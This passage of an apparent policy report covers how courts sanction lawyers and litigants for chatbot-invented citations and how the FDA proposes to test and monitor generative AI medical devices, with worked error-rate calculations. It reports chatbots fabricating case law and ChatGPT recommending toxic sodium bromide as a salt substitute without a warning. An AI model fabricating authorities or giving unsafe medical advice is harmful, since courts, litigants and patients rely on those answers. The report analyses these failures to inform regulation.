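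Banning chatbots from giving medical or legal advice would prevent some invented citations and some bad medical decisions, but people who can't afford a professional would lose the help they have. A ban is also hard to define, since explaining a filing deadline can count as information or as advice depending on how closely the answer fits the person's case. The case for a ban is strongest where a wrong answer can be fatal and free human help is immediately available, such as through a suicide hotline, and much weaker for someone facing foreclosure without a lawyer. Regulators could instead require evidence of safety before release, as Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest for consumer health chatbots, but in the United States this depends on which patient-facing functions the Food and Drug Administration regards as medical devices.

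## Court rules and sanctions for unchecked filings

Courts can penalize anyone who files a document citing a case that a chatbot invented. The person who signs a court document has long been responsible for its contents, and since *Mata v. Avianca* judges have applied this principle to AI-written filings in hundreds of cases. Several states are also rewriting their rules so that anyone who signs a filing expressly vouches for every citation in it.

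### From discovery to penalty

Opposing lawyers often discover a fabricated citation first, because they have to answer the argument it supports. In other cases the judge finds it, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Sometimes neither notices in time. Charlotin attributes the false material in *H. C. v. Contreras*, a California case from May 2026, to both a lawyer and a judge. The appeals court reversed the judgment.

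Once someone has raised the problem, the judge usually issues an order to show cause, which requires the signer to explain by a deadline why the court should not impose a penalty. The order may also require copies of the cited decisions. The signer answers in writing or at a hearing before the judge decides. How honestly the signer responds can matter as much as the original mistake. In December 2025, a federal court in Oregon fined a lawyer $15,500 for citing fake cases and for not being "adequately forthcoming, candid, or apologetic" about it.

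The lightest penalty is a warning. Law360's *Judge Won't Toss Cannabis Co. Rival Suit, Criticizes AI Misuse* reports that in September 2026 a federal judge in Florida called a marijuana company's motion "sloppy lawyering at best and an AI hallucination at worst" but only warned its in-house counsel. Many courts order payment, either as a fine or to cover the opponent's legal fees. In April 2025 a New York judge put the usual range at $1,500 to $5,000. The largest sums now come from fees, because opponents have learned to claim for the hours they spent on a flawed filing. An Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that had found their fake citations.

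A court can also strike the filing, end the case, or remove the lawyer. A Maine court dismissed a self-represented litigant's complaint in June 2023, eight days before the ruling in *Mata*, according to Charlotin. A federal judge in Massachusetts removed a California lawyer who had filed three documents with false citations. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that the lawyer must also pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

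Finally, a court can refer a lawyer to the licensing authority. In August 2026, a Florida appeals court fined and referred a lawyer after finding at least 46 hallucinations in the lawyer's filings (Law360, *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*). The threat of referral can't deter someone who has already lost their license. Hill (2026), in *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*, describes a disbarred Florida lawyer who represented himself and filed large numbers of documents, many of them AI-generated. In November 2026, an appeals court barred him from filing anything more in his case on his own.

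### The legal basis in the United States

In federal civil cases, the main basis for sanctions is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Anyone who signs a filing, lawyer or not, certifies that they have made an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances and that, to the best of their resulting knowledge, the filing's legal arguments rest on existing law or on a reasonable argument for changing it. A lawyer who never looked up a cited case will find it hard to claim a reasonable inquiry, even if they sincerely believed the case existed.

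The rule also limits penalties to what is enough to deter repeat violations, and a judge cannot fine a client for the lawyer's legal arguments. If the opponent asks for sanctions, the signer first gets 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing. Judges can also act without such a request, but the appeals court that covers New York generally requires bad faith when they do. Castel therefore had to establish what the lawyers in *Mata* knew and when.

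Lawyers also have duties to the state that licensed them. Most states base these on model rules from the American Bar Association (ABA). The duty of competence requires adequate knowledge and preparation. The duty of candor forbids false statements of law to a court and requires lawyers to correct any they have made. ABA Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024) applies both duties to generative AI tools. Under the opinion, lawyers must understand a tool's limits and review its output, including citations, before submitting it to a court. For other work, the amount of checking needed depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is advisory, but a state can reprimand, suspend or disbar a lawyer who breaks that state's version of the rules. The Oklahoma Supreme Court publicly reprimanded a lawyer in May 2026 over four cases that ChatGPT had invented.

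### England after *Ayinde*

The leading decision in England and Wales is *Ayinde* (2025), in which the High Court dealt with two incidents together. In the first, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a claim against a London borough. In the second, a claim against a bank, 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on research his client had done with AI. The court referred both lawyers to their regulators. It decided against contempt proceedings, although it thought the barrister's conduct could have justified them. It also warned that guidance alone was not enough and that the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers had to take practical measures.

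Penalties in England range from public criticism to contempt proceedings and referral to the police, as the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес explains in *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026). Judges have since used the milder penalties. In *Cork v Smith*, a May 2026 case involving three fabricated legal provisions, the court publicly admonished the lawyer and referred the matter to the solicitors' regulator.

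A case involving the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) ended without an announced penalty. In April 2026 a senior prosecutor decided to continue the prosecution of a child. Her written record of the decision cited a nonexistent 2024 judgment, *R v J*, three times. A chief prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026), the child's lawyers found the error only after the CPS disclosed the record on October 7. The *Guardian* reported that the citation came from an AI answer to an internet search.

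The prosecutor said she had meant a real case from 2009. The High Court called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error did not affect the outcome, because it found nothing wrong with the legal principles in her record. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) notes that the judges did not indicate any action against her. In July, LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026) had reported an earlier incident in which the CPS cited two fake cases in written submissions to the same court.

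The CPS says it already required staff to check AI output. The false citation was in an internal document, so a rule for people who sign court filings might not have applied to it. The citation went unnoticed for more than five months because nobody with a reason to challenge it could see it.

### What the new rules demand

American law already penalized fabricated citations, so the new rules mainly make the duty explicit and settle what courts can do about a breach.

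| Rule | What it demands | Who must comply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, Rule 2.515 | Cited authorities "exist and are accurately cited" | Everyone who signs a filing | In force since June 15, 2026 |
| Texas, Rule 13 | The signer has verified that citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | Everyone who signs a filing | Proposed in June 2026 |
| California State Bar, candor rule | Lawyers verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate | Lawyers | Proposed; comments closed on August 6, 2026 |
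| California, Rule 10.430 | Courts adopt policies on their own use of generative AI | Courts | In force since September 1, 2025 |
| Connecticut | Filers verify citations, authorities and evidence that AI produced | Lawyers and self-represented litigants | Issued in June 2026 |
| Disclosure orders | Filers state whether they used AI | Depends on the court | In force in some courts; forbidden in Florida's state courts |

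Florida's wording is stricter than Rule 11 in one respect. Under the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), signers still vouch for the grounds of a filing only to the best of their knowledge, but the new statement about authorities has no such qualification. A signer who checks carefully but misses a fake case has made a false representation. The judge can choose not to impose a penalty, or can impose sanctions ranging from a reprimand to dismissal.

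The rule does not define "accurately cited". Read literally, the phrase covers a mistyped page number, but it may not cover a real case cited for something that is not in it. The Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) is clearer because it refers to quotations and holdings. But under an official comment, the rule does not govern disputes about how to interpret existing cases, so a lawyer accused of misrepresenting a source could argue that the dispute is only about interpretation. This matters because misrepresented sources appear in 42% of the matters in Charlotin's database.

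The Texas proposal also requires judges deciding on sanctions to presume good faith, give written reasons and keep the penalty proportionate. Before striking a filing, dismissing a case or holding someone in contempt, they must try lesser sanctions or explain why these would not be enough. The court expected the rule to take effect on October 1, 2026, but Demir, writing later that month, still called it a proposal. He also described the California State Bar's amendment as not yet adopted.

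California's Rule 10.430 addresses errors by the courts themselves, requiring their policies to cover hallucinated output. It applies to court staff, but to judges only for tasks outside their work on decisions. Connecticut instead requires people who file to verify AI output, and a party that breaks this requirement can lose the case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. Pennsylvania may also adopt a verification rule, which Couloumbis (2026), in *PA courts weigh AI verification rules for filers*, describes as under discussion in November 2026.

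### Disclosing AI use or vouching for accuracy

Some judges and districts ask filers to disclose that they used AI. One federal district in Texas requires this disclosure on the first page of a brief, according to JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*. Disclosure could help clerks decide which briefs to check first, because briefs written with AI help probably contain more errors.

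Disclosure does not establish whether the citations are right, and the filers most likely to make mistakes may not disclose anything. Some do not realize they have used AI, since search engines now place AI answers above their results. A duty to verify applies however the error arose, so it avoids this problem. The Supreme Court of Florida chose this approach when it replaced what it called a "patchwork" of local disclosure and certification orders, which courts in the state may no longer impose.

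Neither kind of statement makes anyone check a filing. Pfefferkorn suggests that every court could require lawyers to declare that they understand that AI can make mistakes, but she expects some to sign and still file invented cases.

### Have sanctions deterred anyone?

If sanctions work, unchecked errors should become rarer relative to the number of filings written with AI. Nobody has a reliable count of those filings, so the main evidence is Charlotin's database. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, and it leaves out passing mentions.

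| Date of count | Matters in the database | Added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| December 29, 2025 | 712 | |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 |
| October 19, 2026 | 2,203 | 4.8 |
| Late November 2026 | 2,334 | 3 to 4 |

The daily rate of new cases is more informative than the running total, which can only rise. Charlotin told Bloomberg Government that he was adding two or three cases a day in September 2025 and five or six by December. The pace has not increased since then and may have slowed. Deterrence could explain this, but so could Charlotin's limited time, as he also said that the work was "really starting to feel a bit too much". Judges may also have begun to deal with routine incidents in a single line, which would keep them out of the database.

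Sorting the cases by decision date gives a less encouraging result. Of the October total, 1,264 decisions date from 2026, or 4.3 a day. The other 939 are older. The database held only 712 entries at the end of 2025, so Charlotin found more than 200 of the older decisions later. Even if all of these date from 2025, that year had only about 2.4 decisions a day. The daily rate has therefore risen by a factor of at least 1.8, and more decisions from 2026 will probably turn up.

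The number of recorded cases is a product of several factors:

recorded cases = filings × share written with AI × share of those with an unchecked error × share of errors caught and recorded

Sanctions are meant to make unchecked errors less common in AI-written filings, but the number of recorded cases also depends on AI use and detection. If AI use and detection each grew by half, there would be 2.25 times as many recorded cases without any change in how carefully people check. If there were only 1.8 times as many, unchecked errors would have become 20% less common per AI-written filing. That same increase would imply a larger improvement if detection had grown faster, and possibly none if it had grown more slowly.

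Shah and Levy's detector results for federal complaints show that AI use has clearly grown. Newer models also cite more cases per document, so a filer who checks as carelessly as before will file more errors.

Detection is harder to measure. According to the UNC Law Library, Charlotin's database had 1,058 American cases in early June 2026, while Lexis had attached a warning notice to 889 decisions and Westlaw to 797. Most of the gap between Charlotin and Westlaw is in state courts, where he had about 340 cases and Westlaw had 152. Someone who searches only one source can therefore miss many decisions, and none of the counts includes errors that no court noticed.

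Comparing lawyers with self-represented litigants avoids part of the problem, because both can use the same chatbots but only lawyers can lose a license. Between October 2025 and June 2026, the number of American cases in the database grew about fourfold for both groups, to roughly 420 involving lawyers and 635 involving self-represented litigants. The threat of discipline has had no visible extra effect on lawyers, though it may have had one if their use of AI grew faster than self-represented litigants' use.

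The English record is similarly hard to interpret. Lee (2026) knew of two or three British cases in February 2025. By October 2026, more than a year after *Ayinde*, he had collected 100 in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*. Litigants without a lawyer account for 64% of the cases and lawyers for 18%, with the rest mixed or unclear. He warns that the collection includes suspected and disputed errors and cannot show which group errs more often.

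A better test would be to check every citation in random samples of filings from before and after a rule change. Researchers could do this for Florida's amendment and compare the filings there with filings in states that did not change their rules.

### The case against relying on sanctions

Liu and colleagues call sanctions "reactive and unevenly applied" and argue that they leave the underlying conditions in place. A court usually acts only after the opponent and the judge have lost time, and the sanctions proceedings take more. One New York judge complained that fake citations had forced the court to research the law on attorney misconduct instead of "resolving a routine matter of civil procedure".

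Outcomes differ considerably across the 50 decisions that Charlotin lists for May 19 to 29, 2026, and some were still pending when he recorded them.

| Outcome | Lawyers | Self-represented litigants |
|---|---|---|
| None recorded, or the court declined to impose sanctions | 4 | 8 |
| Warning or admonishment only | 3 | 14 |
| Order to explain or recommended sanctions, still pending | 6 | 0 |
| Filing struck or disregarded, or conditions on future filings | 0 | 5 |
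| Payment only | 1 | 3 |
| Reprimand, removal from the case or referral for discipline | 5 | 0 |
| Judgment reversed | 1 | 0 |

Some of this variation is reasonable, since judges expect more of lawyers and consider whether someone admitted the mistake. But sanctions also varied widely among lawyers. On May 21 a federal court in California imposed no sanction on a lawyer who had cited three cases invented by ChatGPT. The same day, a federal court in Alabama removed a lawyer from a case over four false quotations, barred the lawyer from the court for six months and made a disciplinary referral. Lawyers can hardly predict what sanction an unchecked brief might bring.

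Heavy workloads and poor access to legal databases contribute to the errors. Pfefferkorn found that 90% of the firms in the 114 American cases she examined were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. This does not prove that small firms are more careless, because such firms dominate the American legal profession. However, fines do not reduce a lawyer's workload or improve access to databases. Self-represented litigants often don't know that a chatbot can invent cases, and penalties cannot deter a first mistake by people who have never heard of them.

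Defenders of sanctions reply that the signer is best placed to check the citations. The signer chooses which cases to cite and can look them up before anyone else has spent time on them. If the signer doesn't, the opponent and the judge's clerk must each do so. Lawyers are supposed to read the cases they cite, whatever tool suggested them. Pfefferkorn sympathizes with overworked lawyers but still holds them responsible for every word they sign.

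This reply is convincing for a lawyer with database access who failed to look up whether a case exists. It is weaker for a litigant who cannot afford a database or lacks the training to recognize a misrepresented source. It also does not settle how to make signers check. A lawyer who thinks only about money will skip the check if

q × S < C

where q is the probability that a court catches and punishes the omission, S is the penalty and C is the cost of checking. If checking a brief takes two hours at $300 an hour and q is 5%, the penalty must exceed $12,000 to make checking worthwhile. That is more than twice the top of the range that the New York judge gave in 2025, though damage to a lawyer's reputation adds to the real cost. If courts looked up every citation automatically on filing and q rose to 90% for invented cases, a penalty of about $670 would be enough.

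## Approval and monitoring of medical language models

A medical regulator can keep a dangerous product off the market, whereas courts penalize a false citation after someone files it. The regulator can require evidence from the manufacturer before sale (premarket) and monitoring afterward (postmarket). These powers apply only to products that legally count as medical devices, which excludes most chatbots that patients use at home.

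### When software counts as a medical device

Under US law, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) infers this intent from labels, advertising and other statements. Using a language model does not by itself make a product a device. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, quotes the agency's principle that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices".

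The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Most class II devices that need review reach the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. New kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices can go through the De Novo process instead. Class III devices, the riskiest, normally need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence.

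In 2016 Congress excluded some software from the definition of a device, including administrative tools. The exclusion also covers decision support software that meets four conditions:

- It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or monitoring equipment.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as patient records and guidelines.
- It makes recommendations to health professionals, not to patients.
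- It lets those professionals review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. It had previously treated software that gives a single recommendation as a device, but it now intends not to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the professional must still be able to review the reasons independently. A language model can supply reasons and sources, but that doesn't guarantee that the professional will properly review them. In the CORA study, physicians more often accepted a wrong answer when a cited source seemed to support it.

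Suppose a company builds a chatbot for adults with type 2 diabetes who inject basal (long-acting) insulin once a day. Users type in their morning blood sugar readings, and the chatbot recommends whether to change the dose. It is a device because it gives treatment recommendations directly to patients. A version that shows a doctor the readings, the guideline and a suggested dose might qualify for the exclusion, but probably not if it analyzes data from a continuous glucose monitor.

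### Products outside the device rules

A general chatbot can answer the same insulin question without FDA review, because its developer does not market it for treatment. OpenAI describes ChatGPT Health as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". BMJ's *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian or therapist* (2025) describes a man who asked ChatGPT for a substitute for table salt (sodium chloride). ChatGPT recommended sodium bromide, and weeks later he was in the hospital with bromide poisoning. When his clinicians repeated the question, ChatGPT suggested bromide again without mentioning that it is toxic.

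The definition gives companies a reason to avoid medical claims, even if their products influence medical decisions. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer interviewed by the trade publication MedTech Dive, said that most generative AI tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by handling administrative work. In 2024, Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature that gives personalized wellness recommendations, and said it did not need a premarket submission.

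In September 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with AI, but none with generative AI. Innolitics, however, reports that the FDA cleared a product with a language model in December 2025. The product's maker, UpDoc, uses AI to follow up with patients between visits. The two accounts may define "generative" differently. Innolitics describes the product as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol, so the language model presumably does not choose the treatment.

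### The discussion paper and its two axes of risk

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions about how it should regulate such devices. The paper is neither guidance nor a rule, and the agency left open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices came years before the key guidance, so formal policy on generative AI could take just as long.

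The FDA proposes to judge each function of a product on two axes. The activity axis covers what the function does and how independently it does it, and the other covers how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on the activity axis, which the table applies to the insulin chatbot.

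| Activity | What the insulin chatbot might do |
|---|---|
| Non-directive information | Show how the week's readings compare with the target |
| Action-directing information | Tell the user to inject 2 more units |
| Action under a professional's supervision | Change the prescribed dose once a nurse approves |
| Fully autonomous action | Change the prescribed dose on its own |

Consequences can differ greatly at the same level of activity. In the FDA's examples, advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk, but advice on adjusting basal insulin or on whether chest pain needs emergency care carries a lot. Likewise, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The insulin chatbot would rank high even if it only gave advice, because too much insulin can cause a dangerous drop in blood sugar and the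 user may inject the dose before anyone else sees the recommendation.

The company could not lower the rating by adding "talk to your doctor" to each answer, because the FDA would look at what the answer directs the user to do. The agency would also examine whole, realistic conversations, since a chat can begin with general facts about insulin and end with a recommended dose. It is considering a higher risk rating for patient-facing functions because patients are less able to notice errors. The experiment by Bean and colleagues supports this concern.

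The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to treating a function as riskier just because patients use it. A tool that prepares information for a later clinic visit is much less risky than one that recommends an immediate change of medication. The Chamber also wants objective criteria and worked examples, because manufacturers might otherwise rate similar products differently. Covington identifies two larger gaps. The FDA did not explain which generative tools count as devices, or how positions on the grid relate to classes I, II and III.

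### Ten elements of benchmarking

The proposed premarket evaluation resembles the way doctors qualify, with exams followed by supervised practice. The exams correspond to benchmarking, or running the chatbot on standard test cases without involving patients. The company would have to test the finished chatbot, including its instructions, search system and safeguards, and could not rely on high scores for the foundation model, the general-purpose model it is built on.

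The FDA lists ten elements and would choose among them based on the device's use and risk. The table gives example tests for the insulin chatbot.

| Element | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Recognizing and escalating danger | A user mentions shaking and confusion late in a conversation |
| Staying within scope | A user tries to get a dose for a child |
| Calibration, uncertainty and deferral | The readings conflict, so the chatbot should express doubt and refer the user to a clinician |
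| Clinical knowledge | The user has kidney disease, which raises the risk of low blood sugar |
| Gathering information | The chatbot must ask about missed meals and injections before changing the dose |
| Calculation and measurement | A reading is in different units, or is too high to be plausible |
| Communication | A user with limited reading skills must understand the new dose |
| Robustness and reproducibility | The same readings come in a different order or wording |
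| Performance in subgroups | Accuracy for older users is compared with accuracy for younger ones |
| Agentic skills (only for systems that act) | The chatbot must get a person's approval before it changes a prescription |

The calibration element addresses the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues described. Under the FDA's approach, false confidence about contested or outdated information would count as a safety failure. A chatbot that refused everything would fail the scope element, and sending every user to the emergency department would also count as an error. If the FDA adopted such tests, manufacturers would have a commercial reason to train models to abstain when uncertain, at least in products that need clearance.

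The results depend on who writes and grades the tests. The agency recognizes that public benchmarks may already be in a model's training text, may have become too easy, or may not represent real patients. It wants manufacturers to set their methods and passing scores in advance and to use graders independent of both the manufacturer and the developer of the foundation model. A language model could be a grader under the same conditions. Its grades would also depend on how strict its instructions were, as Fox and colleagues found with their checker, so independence alone would not make them comparable.

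### Five kinds of clinical confirmation

Benchmarks may miss problems that arise when real people use a device, so the FDA would also require clinical confirmation. It describes five approaches, in order of increasing rigor and exposure of patients:

1. In a retrospective evaluation, the company runs the chatbot on messages and readings from past patients.
2. In shadow deployment, the chatbot receives live data from a clinic, but nobody involved in the patients' care sees its recommendations.
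3. In standardized patient interactions, trained actors play people with diabetes.
4. In clinician adjudication, specialists judge the chatbot's answers in real cases, with or without knowing where the answers came from.
5. In a prospective study, patients use the chatbot and researchers follow what happens to them. This can be a randomized trial.

The first two can establish whether the recommended doses are reasonable, but not whether users report their readings correctly or follow the advice. Bean and colleagues found large losses at those steps. A prospective study with real users therefore seems necessary for an insulin chatbot, although the FDA would not require one for every device.

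Such a study must compare the chatbot with a standard, such as the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of a typical clinician. WSGR, a law firm, notes that the FDA also asks about a comparison with the care patients would otherwise get, including no care. A chatbot slightly worse than a specialist might still improve the health of patients who wait three months for a dose adjustment, but it could make care worse for patients whom a nurse already calls every week.

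The U.S. Chamber of Commerce prefers evaluations of specific tasks to a finding of general "competency", which might lead people to believe a device has humanlike abilities. A consultant on device regulation argues in *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are mostly new names for established testing methods. She considers sample size the real difficulty, and the FDA has asked for advice on it.

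### What a test can show about rare errors

Suppose the insulin chatbot gives a dangerous dose with probability p, and a test uses n independent cases. The probability that the test finds no dangerous dose is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that the test leaves plausible at the usual 95% confidence level:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

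| Test cases, all without an error | Highest plausible error rate | Dangerous doses per million answers at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

If a chatbot gives no dangerous doses in n test cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of dangerous doses is about 3/n. A perfect score on 3,000 cases therefore can't rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. A chatbot with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 74% chance of completing that test without an error. A single error raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

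The calculation also assumes that the cases are a random sample of actual use. If 2% of users have severe kidney disease, a sample of 3,000 contains about 60 of them, and even with no errors in the sample, the upper limit on the model's error rate for them is 5%. Rewording the same cases adds much less information than new cases do. ChatGPT Health missed none of the textbook emergencies in the extra test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, which would put the upper limit on its miss rate at 2.3% if the 128 responses were independent. But the responses concerned only four conditions, so they provide little evidence about others.

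The limit also holds only if graders recognize every error. If they notice only half, it doubles from 3/n to 6/n. Penda's audit found no errors in 100 cases, which should have meant an error rate of at most 3% under the 3/n limit, but the later physician review found a much higher rate.

Benchmarks can test for dangers that developers know about with fewer conversations than random samples need. Suppose that 1% of conversations involve a user whose blood sugar is about to drop too low. If developers test 300 such conversations and find no errors, the error rate in this situation is at most 1%, which adds at most 1% × 1% = 0.01% to the overall error rate. Establishing the same limit with a random sample would take about 30,000 conversations. This method doesn't work for dangers that nobody has thought to test.

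Large samples are practical if software can grade the answers, as it can for unit conversions. If clinicians must grade them, 30,000 cases at 10 minutes each would take 5,000 hours. Premarket tests will therefore leave considerable uncertainty about rare errors in open-ended advice, whichever benchmarks the FDA chooses.

### Monitoring after sale

The FDA describes three ways to monitor a device after sale. The first is to repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after significant changes. The second is to have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations. The third is to watch for drift, a gradual loss of performance when users, data or the underlying model change. For example, users of the insulin chatbot might start taking a new weight-loss drug, eat less and need smaller doses.

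Clinician review is the most direct way to find unexpected errors, but reviewers find them late. Suppose a chatbot gives a million dose recommendations a year, 1 in 10,000 of them is dangerous, and clinicians review a random 1%. Reviewers would read 10,000 recommendations a year and could expect to find one dangerous dose. By then, patients would have received about 100. If the error rate were lower, reviewers would take longer to find the first dangerous dose, but patients would still have received about 100 by then, because that number depends only on the share of recommendations reviewed.

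The company can improve on this by reviewing the riskiest conversations more often, such as those with a large dose change, and by following up on users' complaints and hospital visits. The FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could help, and how to evaluate them. An automated monitor could read every conversation, but if it wrongly flagged 1% of a million mostly harmless recommendations, reviewers would have about 10,000 false alarms to check, as many conversations as in the random sample.

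### When the foundation model changes

A change in the foundation model can make earlier evidence outdated even if the device's manufacturer does nothing. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that foundation models can affect refusals, content policies and the format of outputs. After an update, the insulin chatbot might decline dosing questions that it used to answer, or present a dose in a format that another part of the software misreads.

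If an update could affect dosing, reviews of the old version no longer count toward the sample size n. At 10,000 reviewed conversations a year, a model that changes every three months gets only 2,500 reviews per version. Even if reviewers find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate can be no lower than 3/2,500, or 0.12%.

The FDA might require a manufacturer only to document some changes in its own quality system, but to get authorization before making others. For changes it can foresee, the manufacturer could include a predetermined change control plan in its original submission. The plan describes the changes and how they will be tested, so the manufacturer does not need a new submission for each one. The company behind the insulin chatbot could commit in its plan to rerunning all dosing tests before it switches to a new model.

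This only works if the company knows about the change. It can negotiate for advance notice and access to a fixed version of the model. Innolitics proposed in 2024 that manufacturers also rerun a performance test every night to catch unannounced changes. Such a test would reveal a general decline, but probably not a new error that affects 1 in 10,000 users.

Manufacturers may also know little about how the model works or what its training data contained. The FDA therefore suggests a voluntary *Foundation Model Device Master File*, through which the model's developer would give the agency confidential information, such as the sources of its training data, known failures in health care and commitments to announce updates. Device manufacturers could refer to the file with the developer's permission but would still have to show that their own products were safe. A lawyer interviewed by MedTech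 Dive compares this to a maker of gel capsules that gives the FDA its recipe without revealing it to the drug companies that buy the capsules.

The idea's weakness is that participation is voluntary. The FDA itself mentions the "limited incentive to disclose". A developer whose main customers are outside medicine has little to gain from a file that might reveal weaknesses or commit the developer to an update schedule. Device companies might strengthen the incentive by favoring models that have a file.

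### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after it

In a paper, the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the manufacturer monitors it more closely afterward. It received more than 500 comments on the paper, and their advice varies widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The American Medical Association has called for oversight based on risk, and some groups of health care providers asked the FDA to assign responsibility to developers, as reported in Vaidya (2026), *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*.

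Innolitics, which has argued since 2024 for relying less on premarket studies and more on monitoring after launch, makes the most forceful case for this trade. A premarket study covers one version of a model and one group of patients, months before launch, and paying for it before earning any revenue can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring continues as the model and its users change, and it can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has a commercial interest because it sells help with FDA submissions, but the calculation for rare errors supports its point that premarket tests alone are not enough.

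Monitoring also has support outside the industry. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomed the attention to monitoring because she considers current standards too loose. But supporting more monitoring does not mean accepting weaker evidence before sale. Owens also said that vendors do not always keep their products working well, which is a reason for caution about relying on them to do the monitoring.

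The main argument against the trade is that patients are put at risk while the model's faults are being discovered. In the example, about 100 people would receive a dangerous dose for every case that reviewers found. Shadow deployment could supply the same number of real cases without exposing anyone, but it would not show how patients respond. The trade also depends on the FDA acting when monitoring reveals a problem. Lenz thinks the agency may need new legal authority for its monitoring ideas. She adds that its earlier guidance allowed for similar trades, but that it has been reluctant to make them. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts also question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, which state licensing boards mostly regulate in the United States.

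The FDA is already trying something similar on a small scale in its TEMPO pilot, which lets selected companies collect real-world data without first meeting premarket authorization requirements. MedTech Dive names Limbic, whose AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioral therapy by phone, as a participant.

Approving a chatbot before a full trial and monitoring it afterwards is easiest to defend when errors are mild, reversible and quick to show up, as with advice on poison ivy. It is much harder to defend for insulin dosing, where a single error can kill. As a middle course, the company could start with a few hundred users whose doses a nurse approves, and expand only after enough reviewed cases without a serious error. It would earn revenue earlier than with a full premarket trial, and far fewer patients would be exposed to an unsafe chatbot than in a full release.

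### The European Union and the United Kingdom

EU device law also depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose, so general chatbots mostly fall outside it. Under the Medical Device Regulation, device software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, which requires an assessment by a notified body, an outside organization designated by a member state. The software is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. The insulin chatbot would probably be class IIb or III.

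If such a device uses AI, it must also meet the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which cover risk management, data quality and human oversight. These requirements were due to apply to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone this to August 2, 2028. The European Commission has also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the act where the requirements would not apply to them directly.

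The EU has gone further than the United States in requiring disclosure about foundation models. Since August 2, 2025, the AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to give technical documentation to companies that build products on their models, with an exception for some open models. The FDA's master file, by contrast, would be voluntary.

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) still applies rules based on an older EU directive. These rules put much medical software in the lowest class, so manufacturers can declare its compliance themselves. The government plans to move many of these products into higher classes. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had to collect data on their devices' performance more actively and report most serious incidents within 15 days instead of 30. The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, a program that tests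 new AI devices with manufacturers to find out what evidence its rules should require.

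## Liability and a legal duty of accuracy

Device regulation does not cover most general chatbots, and premarket tests cannot rule out rare errors. Liability applies to the harm that these measures do not prevent. A court can order whoever is responsible for an injury to compensate the victim, whether or not a regulator approved the product. Liability also gives companies and professionals a reason to prevent errors, but only if the law places it on someone who can prevent them.

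### Who can avoid an error most cheaply

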